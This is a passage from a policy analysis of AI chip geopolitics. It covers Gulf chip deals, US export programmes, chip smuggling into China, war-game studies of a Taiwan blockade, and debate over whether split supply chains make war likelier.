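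The Gulf states, which have cheap energy and ample capital, have moved closest to an exclusive arrangement with the United States. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. Each authorisation covers roughly 80,000 H100 equivalents, nearly the high estimate of what a Taiwanese ban could keep from China in a year.

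Supporters say these deals tie rich countries to American technology and give Washington a reason to inspect their data centres. Critics worry that Chinese companies will rent the capacity, or that Gulf governments will use their new bargaining power against Washington. The benefits and the risks both depend on supervision after delivery, because a government that already has the chips has less to lose by breaking its promises.

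### Allies and complete AI systems

The United States is also trying to make its offer more attractive. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export complete AI systems. Groups of American companies can propose packages of chips, servers, networking equipment, models, security and applications for particular countries, and federal agencies can help finance them. A government with few engineers may prefer one contract for a working system to buying the parts from separate suppliers. Huawei has also sold telecommunications networks as complete systems.

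In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January 2026. Taiwan took part in the first meeting but did not sign the declaration. The declaration cannot block shipments by itself, so the partnership's effect depends on whether members change their own export laws and share information about buyers.

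These programmes depend on Taiwanese factories even when the only companies in the contract are American. They also compete for the same scarce chips. According to the Institute for Progress, Jensen Huang expected Nvidia to sell at least $1 trillion worth of Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027 and said "we are going to be short". A country that signs up and then waits two years for delivery may turn to another supplier, although China has even less to offer for now.

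### Partial controls and continued diversion

Partial control is the current situation and would continue without a new decision. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. In one, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The purchases were part of much larger contracts and went through companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the government or the defence industry.

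That is about $30,000 a chip, similar to the ordinary price of an H200. A large premium would suggest that controls had made the chips scarce. This price does not suggest a premium, although the average mixes different models and the sample is tiny. Sellers also seemed to have plenty of stock in earlier years. The CNAS (2025) smuggling study found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and the sellers' claims implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. According to the study, those claims are unreliable because a seller can advertise the same chips twice or chips that do not exist.

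Epoch AI has found evidence in indictments and investigative reports that nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. The median estimate for all smuggling is 660,000. If both figures are about right, more than half of the diversion went undetected or unreported.

On this path China would have a mostly separate system of Huawei chips alongside a smaller, expensive supply of Nvidia chips. Smuggled servers are hard to combine into very large clusters because they arrive in small batches and without the manufacturer's support. They are more useful for running models, smaller experiments and military work that needs only a few hundred chips. Rising prices in China, and cases in countries that had none before, would suggest that enforcement was starting to work, while steady prices and more missing servers would suggest that it was not.

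### Wider legal sales

AI infrastructure in the United States and China could also become less divided. If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, computing power inside China would rise by a third from its level at the end of 2025. Chinese companies would run many of their models on chips made in the same Taiwanese factories as their American competitors' chips, though one or two generations older.

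The next negotiations could open that path. 商傳媒 reported that the trade truce between the two countries is due to expire on 10 January 2027 and an arrangement on critical minerals on 27 January. China supplies much of the world's processed rare earths, so it can ask for concessions in exchange for access to them, and Washington has used chip sales as a concession before.

Nvidia's sales to China are unlikely to increase much in the short term. The company has stopped its shipments, its recent scandal makes any new permission politically difficult, and Beijing is still protecting Huawei's market. Nvidia also cannot meet demand, so it would struggle to show that sales to China did not delay American orders. Evidence that Chinese customs officers were letting in a stronger chip would matter more than a new licence for it.

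### A blockade or war

China could stop Taiwan's exports by blockading the island, without invading it. Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade for the CSIS report *Lights Out?* (2025). In most games they set in advance how much force each side could use, from boarding merchant ships to a wider war, but in five the players could escalate as they chose.

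Energy was Taiwan's weakest point. Without new imports, its natural gas would last about ten days, its coal seven weeks and its oil 20 weeks. Gas generates nearly half of Taiwan's electricity, and a chip factory needs a constant supply. TSMC might therefore have to stop production within weeks, even if nobody attacked its plants and its chips could still leave by air. The three researchers concluded that a blockade would be costly and risky for China, because both sides found escalation hard to control once the blockade had begun.

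*The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) reports on 24 war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China failed to conquer Taiwan in most of them, but the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Such games show how a conflict could unfold under stated assumptions. They do not estimate how likely it is, and their players do not face the pressures of a real leader.

Bloomberg Economics modelled the cost in 2024 by combining the loss of Taiwan's chips with disrupted shipping, sanctions and a financial shock. The results are losses of output in the first year:

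| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| World | 5% | 10% |
| United States | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| China | 8.9% | 16.7% |
| Taiwan | 12.2% | 40% |

The world's 10% loss was about $10 trillion. The model probably underestimates how much losing Taiwan's factories would cost today, because the AI boom has made them far more important. Taiwan exported $475 billion of goods in 2024 and $851 billion in the first 11 months of 2026.

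A blockade of Taiwan would reverse which country received more new AI chips. Nvidia would lose almost all its output until someone could package chips in bulk elsewhere. Huawei could still make the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s a year from Chinese parts, at least while SMIC's foreign machines kept working.

A blockade of Taiwan would not quickly give China more computing power than the United States. At the end of 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 10.8 million H100 chips, roughly 72% of a total of 15 million, and China had 1.8 million. China would need 18 years to close that gap of 9 million if it added 500,000 a year. It would need nine years at the rate of almost a million a year that Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach in 2028 with Chinese memory. In practice it would take less time, because old chips fail and Chinese factories would expand. But Nvidia's shipments in 2026 have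 widened the gap, so a blockade would be a slow and very costly way for China to catch up in AI.

This path would become more likely if China bought large amounts of energy and food, withdrew its money from Western banks, or had its coast guard repeatedly inspect ships bound for Taiwan. Bigger gas reserves in Taiwan, packaging plants in Arizona, and stocks of finished chips would reduce the damage. However, companies have little reason to store chips, which lose value every year and which customers want immediately.

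### Whether separate systems would make war less likely

Supporters of separation argue that less computing power would limit China's armed forces and make its leaders less confident of winning. They can also cite Lutnick's argument that the United States could defend Taiwan more easily if it made more of its own chips.

The first claim depends on how much computing power the armed forces need. Training a leading model takes a huge cluster, but a navy can run many useful programs on a few thousand Huawei chips. China already has enough chips for that, and it would presumably supply the military first in a shortage. So export controls are more likely to slow Chinese companies at the frontier than to deprive the armed forces of AI.

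The opposing view, from the silicon shield debate, is that trade with Taiwan gives Beijing something to lose from a war. Much of this restraint remains, because China and Hong Kong still buy roughly $16 billion of chips and electronic parts from Taiwan a month. A division limited to AI chips would leave most of that trade in place.

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, offers a way to reconcile these views in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argues that dependence encourages peace when a country expects trade to continue and war when it expects to be cut off. One of his main cases is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 after an American embargo stopped most of its oil. On this theory, the most dangerous time is during the separation, while China still needs foreign chips but no longer expects to get them.

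China's position differs from Japan's in two ways. Japan's fleet would eventually have had to stop without more oil, whereas the chips China has already installed keep working. Japan could also seize oil fields in Southeast Asia and pump from them, but an army that captured TSMC's factories would be unable to run them. Both differences make a war for chips less rational than a war for oil. But if Chinese leaders come to believe that American AI will soon bring a decisive military advantage, they might attack Taiwan to stop its factories from supplying the United States, even if they did not expect to use the factories themselves.

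Separation would also affect what each side knows about the other. An American company or a licensed operator in Malaysia can see which Chinese customers rent its machines, but not who uses Huawei servers in Inner Mongolia. ChinaTalk argues that, without checks on customers, the US government already cannot tell how China uses or abuses its computing power. If Chinese companies moved entirely to chips in China, Washington would lose the information it could get from companies that rent machines to them. It would have to rely on satellites and spies, and might overestimate what China could do.
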